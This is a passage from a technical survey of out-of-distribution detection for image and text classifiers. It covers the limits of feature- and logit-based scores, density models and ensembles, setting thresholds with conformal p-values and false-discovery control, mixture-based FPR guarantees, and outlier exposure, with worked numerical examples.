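| Vendi novelty score | Increase in the diversity of each class | One main direction describes each class | Classes made up of several distinct types |
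| TV-OOD | Extra layer trained with outliers | Training outliers resemble future ones | Weaker with artificial outliers alone |
| MCM | Similarity to known class names | Unknown images match no name better than the rest | Accepts an unknown object that clearly favours one name |
| NegLabel and EOE | Similarity to known names against negative labels | The negative list covers the unknown objects | Accepts unknown objects missing from the list |

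## Whether a classifier's scores can tell unknown inputs apart

All the assumptions in that table can fail. Li and colleagues argue that a better formula won't fix this, because a score computed from a classifier measures something other than whether an input is OOD. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Training rewards a classifier only for learning features that separate its own classes.
2. An unknown input may share those features. A classifier of cars and trucks has no reason to learn what a dog looks like. If some of the features it uses to recognise trucks also occur in a dog, it may confidently call the dog a truck.
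3. Feature-based scores therefore measure how far an input's features lie from those seen in training, and logit-based scores measure how unsure the classifier is about which known label to choose.
4. An input can be OOD without having either property, and it can have either property without being OOD. Some errors will therefore remain whatever the score.

The step from 1 to 2 needs the most scrutiny, because a network may learn features that its training task doesn't require. A network trained to tell cats from trucks may learn to detect fur, ears and many other features, some of which may happen to distinguish dogs. How often this happens is an empirical question.

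*The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) proposes that deep detectors respond to the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. If so, a detector could miss a small tumour in an otherwise healthy-looking brain scan, because all the familiar features are still there.

### Whether the features contain the difference

A score computed only from the features gives the same value to two inputs with the same features. The best such score ranks inputs by the ratio p(φ | ID) / p(φ | OOD), where φ is the feature vector, ID means in-distribution and OOD means out-of-distribution. If φ has the same distribution for ID and OOD inputs, the ratio is 1 everywhere and no such score can do better than chance.

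Li and colleagues tested how well the features of four ImageNet classifiers separate in-distribution (ID) from out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. They trained a linear classifier, which they call the oracle, on the features of labelled ID and OOD examples and tested it on held-out examples from the same datasets. They treat the gap between the oracle's AUROC and 100% as an error that no feature-based method can remove. Even the oracle could not completely separate ImageNet's images from those in ImageNet-OOD, a set of images of objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

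A linear oracle sets an upper bound only on the performance of linear scores. The nearest-neighbours score, which is not linear, can separate a ring-shaped class from unknown inputs in the middle of the ring, and a linear oracle cannot. In practice the difference seems small. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, ran a similar oracle on 11 ImageNet classifiers and five OOD datasets. Its average AUROC was 98.9%, and replacing the linear fit with a small neural network raised that only to 99.1%.

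The clearest example of missing information comes from a small experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 images of airplanes, cats and trucks. The network classified these with 95% accuracy, but images of dogs produced almost the same features as images of cats, and the Mahalanobis score detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 53.7%. A network can separate such different classes without learning much that is specific to cats, so the experiment shows that this failure can happen, not how common it is. But a classifier that separates healthy brains from brains with Alzheimer's has only two classes, and in this respect it may be closer to Li's network than to one trained on ImageNet.

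Features can also lack the information needed to tell unknown inputs apart in much larger studies, such as *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict the properties of materials. It includes probes that, like the oracle, learn from labelled OOD examples. Their average AUROC was about 54%, and they were near chance in most settings, so no score computed from those features could separate the inputs well.

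A very low AUROC can also occur because the supposedly OOD class was in the training data. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports an AUROC of 32.6% on a collection of documents with memos as the OOD class. The model had trained on memos, and the detector had used them as examples of ID data. After memos were removed from the training data and the model was retrained, the same method scored 91.1%. This mistake does not explain the result from Li and colleagues, because the dogs in their experiment were new to the network.

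Balachandran then ran 19 settings without the leak. A linear classifier with access to the labels separated ID from OOD inputs with AUROCs of 87% to 100%, and no detector without labels matched it. In one of the harder cases, messages from a newsgroup about Mac hardware, the classifier reached 88% while the detectors scored between 51% and 60%. Balachandran regards this gap as the same one Li and colleagues found, measured on different data.

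### Whether a detector can find it

A detector can miss information in its features because most of them are irrelevant to any particular OOD input. Suppose each input has 100 independent features. For ID inputs, every feature has mean 0 and variance 1. OOD inputs differ only in that one feature has mean 3. Squared distance from the ID mean gives an AUROC of 97% on that feature alone but about 67% on all 100, because random variation in the other 99 obscures the difference.

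As a test, Li and colleagues used the OOD data to choose the features for the Mahalanobis score. For each OOD dataset, they applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, to the ID and OOD features together. They kept 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever number gave the best AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average, and for the two vision transformers it achieved nearly all of the improvement that a better score could give. But the best directions differed between datasets. With one of the transformers, the 32 directions that helped to detect ImageNet-OOD made it harder to detect images of textures and iNaturalist images of plants and animals.

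Some of those 10 points may be recoverable without OOD data, because part of the gap may come from a flaw in the distance measure. The experiment used plain Mahalanobis distance, which Müller and Hein improved on most ImageNet models just by scaling all feature vectors to the same length.

Lee and Kang measured the rest of the problem more directly. They fitted detectors to some OOD datasets, then tested them on new images from one of those datasets and on a dataset they had left out. The table gives the average AUROCs.

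| What the detector fits | ImageNet, same OOD dataset | ImageNet, new OOD dataset | CIFAR-100, same OOD dataset | CIFAR-100, new OOD dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.1% | 89.1% | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| 13 summaries of the distances to class means | 92.1% | 90.2% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| All features, linearly | 98.9% | 91.7% | 94.5% | 74.7% |

The oracle, in the last row, loses most of its advantage on a new dataset, and on CIFAR-100 it then does worse than a score made without any OOD examples. It had learned to recognise particular datasets rather than novelty. Its 98.9% is therefore a poor guide to what a deployed detector could achieve, even one trained on some OOD examples.

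Geometry explains the loss. Let Δ be the displacement from the average ID input to the average input of some OOD dataset, measured relative to the spread of the features. A linear fit to that dataset separates it from the ID data by ‖Δ‖. A fit to other OOD datasets points in a different direction, at an angle θ to Δ, and separates it by only ‖Δ‖ cos θ. The loss is therefore

‖Δ‖ (1 − cos θ)

The average cosine was 0.42 for detectors given information about which class an input was near, and 0.91 for detectors given only the pattern of distances to the class means, without which distance belonged to which class. Different unknown datasets lie near different classes, but their patterns of distances are alike. This is good evidence that the best directions depend on the OOD data. It also shows that unknown inputs have something in common, which ordinary distance scores already use.

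Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) point out in *COSTARR* that small weights in a classifier's last layer shrink features that matter little for the known classes but could reveal unknown ones. Their detector uses the features both before and after this weighting, so it can recover information the last layer discards, though not features the network never learned. It outperformed earlier methods on several types of network.

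### Label uncertainty and OOD uncertainty

Scores computed from the logits have all of these problems too, because the logits are computed from the features. Using them also means treating uncertainty about which known label is right as uncertainty about whether any known label is right.

A photograph of a desk can fit both "keyboard" and "mouse", two ImageNet classes, so it has the same problem as the husky that resembled a malamute. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find ImageNet images that fit several labels, then tried to separate them from ImageNet-OOD with several logit-based scores. The AUROC was only around 60%, even though the networks included a large one pretrained on web-scale data. These are ImageNet's most ambiguous images, so the figure is a poor guide to average performance, but it shows which familiar inputs a detector will tend to flag.

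The networks also made the opposite error on images of striped textures, where they were as confident as on ImageNet images and detection was close to chance. Across 14 networks and three OOD datasets, the maximum softmax probability had an average FPR@95 of 66.5%. The maximum logit and the energy score were only slightly better, at just over 60%.

Combining the two sources did not reliably improve detection. Li and colleagues added the Mahalanobis score to the maximum softmax probability. This improved detection of textures for some networks but gave no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. ViM's results were similarly inconsistent.

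The paper's language example is less convincing. The language model BART had learned from the Multi-NLI dataset to decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. On sentence pairs from SNLI, a dataset based on image captions, the FPR@95 was 95% to 96%, no better than guessing. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so its sentences are ID under the class definition and BART may well classify them correctly. For QNLI, a dataset made from questions about Wikipedia, the paper's text gives an FPR@95 above 92%, while its results table gives 83% to 88%. The result shows that the scores cannot detect a change in the source of the sentences, but not whether they should.

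### The Invisible Gorilla effect

Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* that making an unfamiliar object look more like the known ones often makes it easier to detect, as could happen if scores depend on what a classifier has learned to look at. They named the effect after a psychology experiment in which people counting passes between basketball players in white shirts often failed to notice a person in a black gorilla suit.

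In one study, researchers trained networks to classify skin lesions as malignant or benign, using only images without ink marks or colour charts, and then tested whether detectors flagged images that contained them. The Mahalanobis score had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink, which is closer to the reddish colour of lesions, than for black ink. Across the whole study, the researchers labelled the colour of unfamiliar objects in 11,355 images and tested 40 detection methods on seven benchmarks. Most methods did worse when the object's colour differed from that of the region the classifier relied on.

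Red marks might differ from black ones in other ways, such as size or position, so Anthony and colleagues also recoloured the charts digitally and found the same effect. A test with chest X-rays provides stronger evidence because it changed the classifier and kept the objects the same. The network had to recognise enlarged hearts, which look bright on an X-ray, and the unfamiliar objects were small squares of varying brightness. The AUROC was 6.3% lower on average for dark squares than for bright ones. When the network was trained on images with artificially darkened hearts, the AUROC was instead 4.3% lower for bright squares than for dark ones.

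Feature-based methods lost 7.1 points on average when the colours were dissimilar, and confidence-based methods lost 1.5. The smaller loss does not make confidence-based methods safer, because none of them reached an AUROC of 80% for any colour on the colour charts, while seven of the 17 feature-based methods still had AUROCs above 90% for dissimilar colours.

Anthony and colleagues suggest that colour differences lie mostly along directions in which the training features already vary a lot. The Mahalanobis score gives less weight to those directions, so a large change in colour barely affects it. The directions that best separated similar from dissimilar colours tended to have high variance, with a rank correlation of 0.47. Removing the five most colour-sensitive directions narrowed the gap for several methods, and directions found using colour charts also worked for ink, but finding them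 required examples of the unfamiliar objects. Varying the colours of the training images needs no such examples, but it helped some methods and harmed others. Strong variation also lowered classification accuracy by 5.5 points.

Most of this evidence concerns covariate shift, because a lesion with ink beside it is still malignant or benign. The shift still matters, since purple ink lowered the classifier's accuracy by 20 points and black ink by 9. The effect also appeared in the study's photographs of pills and metal nuts, where ink counted as a new kind of defect, but those tests had only 18 and 16 OOD images.

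### Models of the input density

An alternative is to replace the classifier with a generative model, which estimates the probability density p(x) of the ID inputs, and to count inputs with low density as OOD. Li and colleagues object that density also does not measure how likely an input is to be OOD. By Bayes' rule, that probability depends on the ratio p(x | OOD) / p(x), which p(x) alone does not determine.

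In one example, ID inputs come from a normal distribution N(0, 1), with mean 0 and variance 1, and OOD inputs come from N(2, 1). The logarithm of the ratio of the OOD density to the ID density is then 2x − 2, so the best detector flags large values of x. Its AUROC is 92.1%. A detector that uses a perfect model of the ID density flags values far from 0 on either side, so it gives −3 and 3 the same score, even though 3 is about 55 times more likely under the OOD distribution and −3 is about 3,000 times more likely under the ID distribution. Its AUROC is 85.5%.

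A density model that wrongly places the ID mean at −1 does better, with an AUROC of 91.9%, and it approaches the optimum as the assumed mean goes to minus infinity. But the error helps only because the OOD inputs lie on the right. If they came from N(−2, 1) instead, this model would have an AUROC of 50%, while the perfect model would still have 85.5%. The example therefore proves that density is not the best score for a known OOD distribution, but not that it is a bad choice when nobody knows where the OOD inputs will be. Ranking inputs by p(x) is optimal if OOD inputs are equally likely everywhere.

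What counts as "equally likely everywhere" depends on how the inputs are described. If one person records brightness and another records its logarithm, the same images will have different densities and may rank differently. The ratio is unaffected because both densities change by the same factor. Density also depends on how much detail the model captures. Suppose a training set contains equal numbers of cats and dogs, divided among 10 cat breeds and 1,000 dog breeds. A model that captures the frequency of each breed will give any particular dog a hundredth of the density of a cat, although both are in-distribution.

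Real models show the same conflict between modelling the ID data well and detecting OOD inputs. Li and colleagues started with the Gaussian model behind the Mahalanobis score and gradually replaced its covariance matrix with the identity matrix, which contains no information about the data's spread. The model fitted ImageNet features worse and worse, but its AUROC for ImageNet-OOD kept rising. A diffusion model (a type of image generator) trained on ImageNet failed badly at detecting textures, which it could often reconstruct accurately without having trained on them.

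Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, instead blame poor density estimation for the worst failures, in which a model assigns higher density to OOD images than to ID ones. This is plausible for far-OOD images, since a perfect model of face photographs would give almost no density to a photograph of a truck. It cannot explain the normal-distribution example, where the density is exact and the detector still falls short. Better generative models could therefore remove some of the worst failures without achieving the best possible detection.

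### Ensembles and larger networks

An ensemble is a set of networks trained separately for the same task. If they disagree about an input, that may be a sign that the training data did not settle the answer. The usual way to measure this splits the uncertainty of the averaged prediction into two parts:

H(E[p]) = E[H(p)] + I(Y; Θ)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, p is one network's predicted probabilities, and E averages over the networks. The last term, epistemic uncertainty, measures how much we would learn about the label Y from knowing which network Θ made the prediction. If two networks both give cat and dog 50% each, all of the uncertainty is in the first part. If one is certain of cat and the other of dog, all of it is epistemic.

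Li and colleagues argue that epistemic uncertainty cannot be the right quantity for detecting OOD inputs, because it shrinks as in-distribution (ID) data accumulate. With unlimited ID data, only one setting of the parameters would remain plausible and epistemic uncertainty would be zero for every input, yet OOD inputs would still exist. They tested this on the classes airplane, dog and truck, using a fixed network with a probabilistic last layer. As the training set grew, detection got worse and its performance approached that of an ordinary single classifier.

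The experiment is a favorable case for the argument, because a last layer has few parameters and data can determine them. A whole network is far less constrained, and many settings of its parameters may give the same predictions on every ID input but different ones elsewhere. More ID data would not remove those differences. The result is therefore a good reason to distrust uncertainty estimates from the last layer alone, but a weaker reason to distrust ensembles of whole networks.

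Li and colleagues accept that larger networks and more varied pretraining data help. Among 54 models, the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability rose roughly in line with ImageNet accuracy until accuracy reached about 75%, after which the results varied more. But even for DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a very large network pretrained on web-scale images, the oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD was over 5%. The best of six practical scores did worse than the oracle for every model, and choosing features with knowledge of the OOD data removed much of the difference. The main problem for large models seems to be identifying the useful features they already have.

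Newer networks have improved the results on many OOD datasets. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested EVA02-L, a strong ImageNet classifier, with 21 detectors and reported the best one for each dataset. The FPR@95 was 1.2% for photographs of plants, 5.8% for a broad collection of everyday images and 18.8% for ImageNet-OOD. These figures overstate the detectors' performance a little, since nobody could choose the best detector for each dataset in advance. The ImageNet-OOD figure also overstates how well the network handles unknown objects. EVA02-L was pretrained on ImageNet-21k, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD comes, so it had probably seen some of the "unknown" objects before. Li and colleagues found a sudden jump in AUROC for networks with this kind of pretraining.

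Larger models improved detection much less on the hard near-OOD photographs of Fi-ImageNet-1k. The lowest FPR@95 was 80.2% for a ResNet-50 and 64.4% for DINOv3-7B, which has about 260 times as many parameters. Vision-language models did well on these photographs when given the objects' true names, so missing information was not the main reason for the errors, at least for those models.

### Flagging mistakes instead

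Guerin, Delmas and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that researchers should judge a safety monitor by how well it discards incorrect predictions, not by how well it detects OOD inputs. By this standard, a monitor has no reason to flag a pair of image captions that BART labels correctly, even if the pair is OOD. If a classifier misclassifies a lesion because of purple ink, the monitor should flag it, even though the lesion belongs to a known class.

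The simplest score, the maximum softmax probability, is well suited to detecting inputs that the classifier gets wrong. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky found that more complex detectors do about as well or worse when the task is to detect these failures rather than inputs from new classes. Uncertainty about the label helps detect failures because an unsure classifier is often wrong.

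Changing the goal answers only some of the objections. Labeling a dog as a cat is a mistake under either goal, and the scores still don't reveal it. A photograph of a desk that fits both "keyboard" and "mouse" will still get a low score, even though either label is right. For inputs from new classes, the two goals coincide because every prediction is wrong. If a patient's disease is missing from the training classes, the detector should flag the case under either goal.

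A system can also check both whether an input is ID and whether its predicted label is right. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate score for each and accepts an input only if both scores pass their thresholds. Using a specialised OOD score alongside the maximum softmax probability helped considerably with far-OOD inputs but only marginally with near-OOD ones. This fits the rest of the evidence that the scores work when unknown inputs look plainly different but add little when a person would also have to look closely.

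Li, Lu and their colleagues criticize classifier-based detection and recommend methods that at least try to estimate the probability that an input comes from another distribution. Such an estimate requires either an assumption about that distribution or examples from it. They also tested training with outliers and adding an extra "unknown" class, and found that the extra class worked only when the examples resembled later out-of-distribution inputs. In a clinic, this would mean collecting scans of diseases similar to those the classifier would otherwise miss.

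## Setting a threshold without human labels

OOD examples are as scarce for setting a threshold as for designing a score, so most developers choose the threshold from ID data alone. They compute scores for ID inputs held out from training and pick the λ that accepts 95% of them. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) describes a more elaborate version based on p-values, but it still suggests a cut-off that accepts 95% of ID data. Developers therefore know in advance that about one ID input in twenty will go to a specialist unnecessarily.

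This rule does not limit the FPR, which depends on where the OOD scores fall relative to λ. ID data contain no information about that. Vishwakarma and colleagues cite FPRs of 60% to 96% under this rule on OpenOOD, a standard benchmark. Yamada and colleagues give a range of 32% to 91% with CIFAR-10 as the ID data.

The FPR can vary just as much for a single detector. *Principled Out-of-Distribution Detection via Multiple Testing* (Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues, 2023) tested the energy score on a network trained on CIFAR-10, with a threshold that accepted 90% of ID images. The FPR was 3% for photographs of scenes and 58% for photographs of house numbers.

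### A worked example

Vishwakarma and colleagues test their own method on simulated scores that make the problem easy to calculate. ID scores follow N(5.5, 4²) and OOD scores follow N(−6, 4²), so both have a standard deviation of 4. In a normal distribution, 95% of values lie above the point 1.645 standard deviations below the mean, so the 95% rule gives

λ = 5.5 − 1.645 × 4 = −1.08

This threshold is 4.92 above the OOD mean, or 1.23 standard deviations, and 10.9% of OOD scores exceed it. A user who will tolerate an FPR of at most α = 5% needs a threshold 1.645 standard deviations above the OOD mean:

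λ = −6 + 1.645 × 4 = 0.58

The TPR then falls from 95% to 89.1%. If 200 of 1,000 inputs are OOD, as in the main simulation, raising the threshold from −1.08 to 0.58 stops about 12 more OOD inputs but also sends about 47 more ID inputs to a specialist. That is probably worthwhile for brain scans, but a developer with only ID data would not know the option existed.

The second calculation relied on the OOD mean, which in one simulation moves from −6 to −5 halfway through.

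| Threshold λ | TPR | FPR with OOD mean −6 | FPR with OOD mean −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.08 | 95.0% | 10.9% | 16.3% |
| 0.58 | 89.1% | 5.0% | 8.2% |
| 1.58 | 83.7% | 2.9% | 5.0% |

After the change, the threshold that used to meet the 5% limit has an FPR of about 8.2%. The TPR stays the same, so the increase in FPR again can't be detected from ID data.

The 95% rule can also move the threshold when it should stay the same. If the mean ID score falls from 5.5 to 4.5 and the developer reapplies the rule, λ drops to −2.08 and the FPR rises to 16.3%, even though the OOD inputs have not changed.

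### Conformal p-values

Conformal prediction turns the 95% rule into an exact guarantee for a finite sample. It needs n calibration inputs, which are ID examples that played no part in training the score. The conformal p-value of a new input x is

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration inputs with g(xᵢ) ≤ g(x)) / (n + 1)

Suppose nine calibration scans have scores of 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. A new scan with a score of 2.5 has one calibration scan below it, so its p-value is (1 + 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.2. A scan with a score of 1 has a p-value of 0.1, the lowest possible with nine calibration scans.

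The detector flags x if p(x) ≤ t, where t is a level the user chooses. If x is ID, it is flagged with probability at most t. This is because a new ID scan is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking, so it has a one in ten chance of coming last. The argument requires only exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the ten scans is equally likely. The bound holds for any score, however bad, and for any distribution. It fails if the hospital buys a new scanner after collecting the calibration scans.

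*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) stresses that the guarantee also relies on keeping the calibration data separate from the training data. With the nearest-neighbours score, for instance, every training example is its own nearest neighbour, at distance zero, so calibrating on training examples would make almost any new scan look anomalous.

With a large calibration set and t = 0.05, this is the 95% rule with a small correction. In the worked example, the FPR is still 10.9% before the OOD scores shift and 16.3% after. The guarantee holds both times because it covers only ID inputs. A large p-value also does not mean that an input is probably ID. An OOD input with a score of 5.5 gets a p-value of about 0.5, like a typical ID input. As *ConformalGuard* (2026) points out in a study of language-model classifiers, conformal calibration selects an operating point but does not improve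 how a score ranks inputs.

No other method can guarantee a useful FPR from ID data alone. Suppose scans of some unknown disease have the same score distribution as ID scans. Any threshold that accepts 95% of ID scans will accept 95% of these too. ID data cannot rule this out, so guaranteeing a useful FPR would require flagging almost everything. Magesh and colleagues accept this limit and give no guarantee for the share of OOD inputs their method detects.

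### Guarantees for a single calibration set

Even the guarantee for ID inputs is weaker than it looks, because it is an average over all the calibration sets a user might have collected. A hospital has only one. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, examine how much this matters. For continuous scores, the share of ID inputs flagged at level t varies between calibration sets according to a known distribution:

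Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ), where ℓ is (n + 1)t rounded down

With 100 calibration inputs and t = 0.1, the detector flags just under 10% of ID inputs on average, but about one calibration set in 18 produces a detector that flags more than 15%. With 1,600 calibration inputs, the detector is very unlikely to flag more than 12%.

To fix this, they replace each p-value with a somewhat larger one. The adjusted p-values are calibration-conditional, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ, the guarantee holds at every level t for the user's calibration set. With 1,000 calibration inputs and δ = 0.1, one such adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038.

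The adjustment makes the detector flag fewer inputs. A user who wants to flag at most 3.8% of ID inputs must set the threshold where only 2.5% of calibration scores fall below it. In the worked example, this lowers λ from about −1.6 to −2.3 and raises the FPR from 13.6% to 18.0%. The guarantee about ID inputs is firmer, but the detector misses more OOD inputs, which is worse for a clinic worried about missed diseases.

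### Many inputs and several scores

When OOD inputs are rare, most flagged inputs may be ID. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD, the 95% rule in the worked example flags about 89 of them and 495 ID inputs. A specialist would find that 85% of the flagged inputs were ID. The expected value of this share is the false discovery rate.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate for a batch of m inputs to a level q that the user chooses. It sorts the inputs' p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest i for which the i-th p-value is at most i·q/m, and flags the inputs with the i smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues proved that this limit holds on average with ordinary conformal p-values, even though the p-values all depend on the same calibration set.

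That shared dependence does invalidate Fisher's method, which combines the p-values to test whether a batch contains any OOD inputs. If the batch is three times the size of a large calibration set, a test designed to raise a false alarm 5% of the time will raise one 20.5% of the time.

A method can have a low false discovery rate and still miss nearly all outliers. Bates and colleagues set the limit on this rate at 20% and ran the procedure on several standard datasets. It met the limit on both Shuttle and ALOI, but it found 98% of the outliers in Shuttle and essentially none in ALOI.

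Later work has made such rules more flexible. *A Provable Decision Rule for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ma, Zou and Liu, 2024) generalises the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, and *An Online Statistical Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ma, Zou and Liu, 2025) proposes a rule that controls the false discovery rate in online testing. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) bounds the share of flagged inputs that are ID, and its bounds hold for many cut-offs at once.

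Multiple testing can also combine several scores for one input. Adding the scores together is risky, because an OOD input that raises one score by 1 and lowers another by 1 leaves the sum unchanged. Magesh and colleagues instead compute a conformal p-value from each of M scores and sort them. They flag the input if, for any i, the i-th smallest p-value is at most

i·t / (M·C), where C = (1 + ε)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M)

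The sum of fractions in C allows for any dependence between the scores, and ε allows for an unlucky calibration set. If the calibration set is large enough, then with probability 1 − δ the detector flags at most a share t of ID inputs. The correction is strict enough that, with 11 scores, t = 0.1 and ε = 1, an input that looks unusual on only one score needs a p-value of 0.0015 or less to be flagged. A p-value that low is impossible with fewer than 664 calibration inputs, but the experiments used 5,000.

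Combining nine scores gave FPRs between 2.2% and 5.4% in the CIFAR-10 experiment where the energy score alone gave between 3% and 58%. A simpler correction, which compares every p-value with the same strict cut-off, gave between 3.5% and 8.9%, so most of the benefit seems to come from using several scores. This is encouraging for users who do not know what kind of OOD input to expect. But the experiment covered only four OOD datasets, and none of them was CIFAR-100, the usual near-OOD test for CIFAR-10.

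### Recovering OOD scores from a mixture

Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2022), in *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories*, do obtain a guarantee for OOD inputs, by adding a second source of information. Besides clean ID data, they use wild data: unlabelled inputs from deployment, of which an unknown few are OOD. Write F(λ) for the share of scores at or below λ. If a fraction γ of the wild data is OOD, then

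F_mix(λ) = (1 − γ)·F_ID(λ) + γ·F_OOD(λ)

and rearranging gives

F_OOD(λ) = [F_mix(λ) − (1 − γ)·F_ID(λ)] / γ

The FPR is 1 − F_OOD(λ). The method estimates F_mix from the wild data and F_ID from the clean data, then picks the lowest λ whose estimated FPR is at most a target q.

The FPR can be estimated by counting, without identifying any individual OOD input. In the worked example with γ = 0.2, the 1,000 wild inputs comprise 800 ID and 200 OOD inputs, and about 277 of them score below the threshold of 0.58. In the clean data, 10.9% of ID inputs score that low, which accounts for about 87 of the 800 ID inputs. The other 190 must be OOD, so 10 of the 200 OOD inputs score above the threshold and the FPR is 5%.

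The weakness is that small errors in the counts become large errors in the FPR. If 10 more wild inputs happened to score below 0.58, the estimated FPR would be zero. In general, if F_mix and F_ID are each wrong by at most e, then F_OOD can be wrong by

e/γ + e(1 − γ)/γ = e(2 − γ)/γ

which is 9e when γ = 0.2. Liu and colleagues combine this with a standard bound on e. With n inputs in each dataset, the true FPR is at most q + ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

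n > ½ · ln(2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))) · (1/ε²) · ((2 − γ)/γ)²

For 95% confidence and q = ε = 5%, which guarantees an FPR of at most 10%, each dataset needs about 71,000 inputs if γ is 0.2, about 315,000 if γ is 0.1, and about 35 million if γ is 0.01. The method needed less data than this in simulations, but it often missed its target with small samples and few OOD inputs.

Collecting wild inputs where OOD inputs are more common, such as at a clinic that sees many unusual patients, reduces the amount of data needed. The resulting threshold remains valid where OOD inputs are rarer, provided they come from the same OOD distribution.

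### A wrong γ or a poor score

Somebody still has to supply γ. An upper bound is enough for the guarantee, as long as OOD inputs tend to have lower scores than ID ones. But if the user enters a value γ′ above the true γ, the method counts some ID inputs as OOD, and with unlimited data its estimate of the FPR becomes

[γ·FPR(λ) + (γ′ − γ)·TPR(λ)] / γ′

To keep this below q, the method must also reject ID inputs, which limits the TPR to at most q·γ′/(γ′ − γ). The next table applies this bound to the worked example, with a true γ of 0.2 and a target FPR of 5%.

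| Value of γ entered | Threshold λ | TPR | True FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | −1.70 | 96.4% | 14.1% |
| 0.20 | 0.58 | 89.1% | 5.0% |
| 0.21 | 2.72 | 75.7% | 1.5% |
| 0.22 | 5.25 | 52.5% | 0.2% |
| 0.40 | 10.63 | 10.0% | Almost 0% |

A reasonably careful expert might say "at most 40%" when the true figure is 20%, and the resulting detector would flag nine out of ten ID inputs. Liu and colleagues found the same sensitivity on real data. Overstating γ by no more than 0.01 raised the share of ID inputs flagged by up to 24.6 percentage points, but raised the share of OOD inputs detected by at most 4.7 percentage points.

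The wild data cannot determine γ, because every value above the true one also fits them. Relabeling some of the ID inputs as OOD would describe the same mixture. Estimators therefore look for the smallest γ that fits. Underestimating γ is the dangerous error, as the first row of the table shows. Liu and colleagues compared nine estimators and found that most improved with more data, but two tended to underestimate γ.

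Large conformal p-values give another estimate of γ. Half of all ID inputs should have p-values above 0.5, so doubling the share of wild inputs above 0.5 estimates the ID share. In the worked example, this puts γ at 0.199, very close to the true value. But if the OOD scores centred on 1.5 instead of −6, as they might for near-OOD inputs, 16% of OOD inputs would also have p-values above 0.5, and the estimate would fall to 0.14. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) turns this kind of estimate into an upper bound on γ, but only under an assumption that is hard to check without labels: ID inputs must have fewer large p-values than expected, and this shortfall must exceed the number of OOD inputs with large p-values.

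A poor score doesn't invalidate the guarantee but can make it useless. With OOD scores centred on 1.5, an FPR of 5% requires a threshold of 8.08, which lowers the TPR to 26%. On six standard datasets, Liu and colleagues found that the share of ID inputs flagged ranged from 0.06% to 85%, depending mainly on how well the score separated the classes.

The method also assumes that the ID inputs in the wild data resemble the clean ones. Suppose a new scanner lowers the scores of the wild ID inputs by half a point on average. The method then counts the extra low scores as OOD, sets the threshold too low, and has a true FPR of about 10.8% instead of 5%. The OOD distribution has to stay the same too, which Liu and colleagues consider reasonable for a survey of insect species but not when an adversary chooses the inputs.

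Wild data can also help train the score itself. But the most direct way to find γ is to have people label a random sample of wild inputs, and those labels can also set the threshold without γ.

| Rule | What it needs | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept 95% of ID data | Held-out ID data | A TPR of about 95% | The FPR |
| Conformal p-value | Held-out ID data exchangeable with future ID inputs | At most a share t of ID inputs flagged, averaged over calibration sets | The FPR; the result for one particular calibration set |
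| Calibration-conditional p-value | The same, with independent inputs | The same limit for most individual calibration sets | The FPR, which tends to rise |
| Benjamini–Hochberg procedure | Conformal p-values for a batch of inputs | A limit on the expected share of ID inputs among those flagged | How many OOD inputs it misses |
| Several scores combined | Several scores and a large calibration set | At most a share t of ID inputs flagged, with high probability | The FPR, though it varied less in tests |
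| Mixture method with an upper bound on γ | Clean ID data, much wild data, a valid bound and a stable OOD distribution | A limit on the FPR, with high probability | The TPR, which can collapse if the bound is loose or the score is poor |
| Mixture method with an estimated γ | Clean ID data and wild data | No firm limit | Both rates, if the estimate is wrong |

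## Training with outliers and unlabelled deployment data

Moving the threshold cannot help much when a score gives ID and OOD inputs similar values. Training can change the score itself if the developer has some OOD inputs to train on. These can come from an unrelated dataset assembled in advance or from the wild data the model receives in deployment.

### Outlier exposure

Outlier exposure shows a classifier extra inputs that belong to none of its classes and trains it to be unsure about them. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) proposed the method, arguing that varied images and text are available in enormous quantities. The loss is

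L = average of ℓ(f(x), y) over ID examples + w · average of ℓ(f(x′), u) over outliers

Here ℓ is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, and u is the uniform distribution, which gives each of the K classes a probability of 1/K. The constant w sets the weight of the outlier loss. With three classes, an outlier with predicted probabilities (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) has a loss of 2.03, while equal probabilities give the minimum of 1.10. Training therefore pushes predictions on outliers towards uniform, which lowers their maximum softmax probability. A related method lowers their energy score instead.

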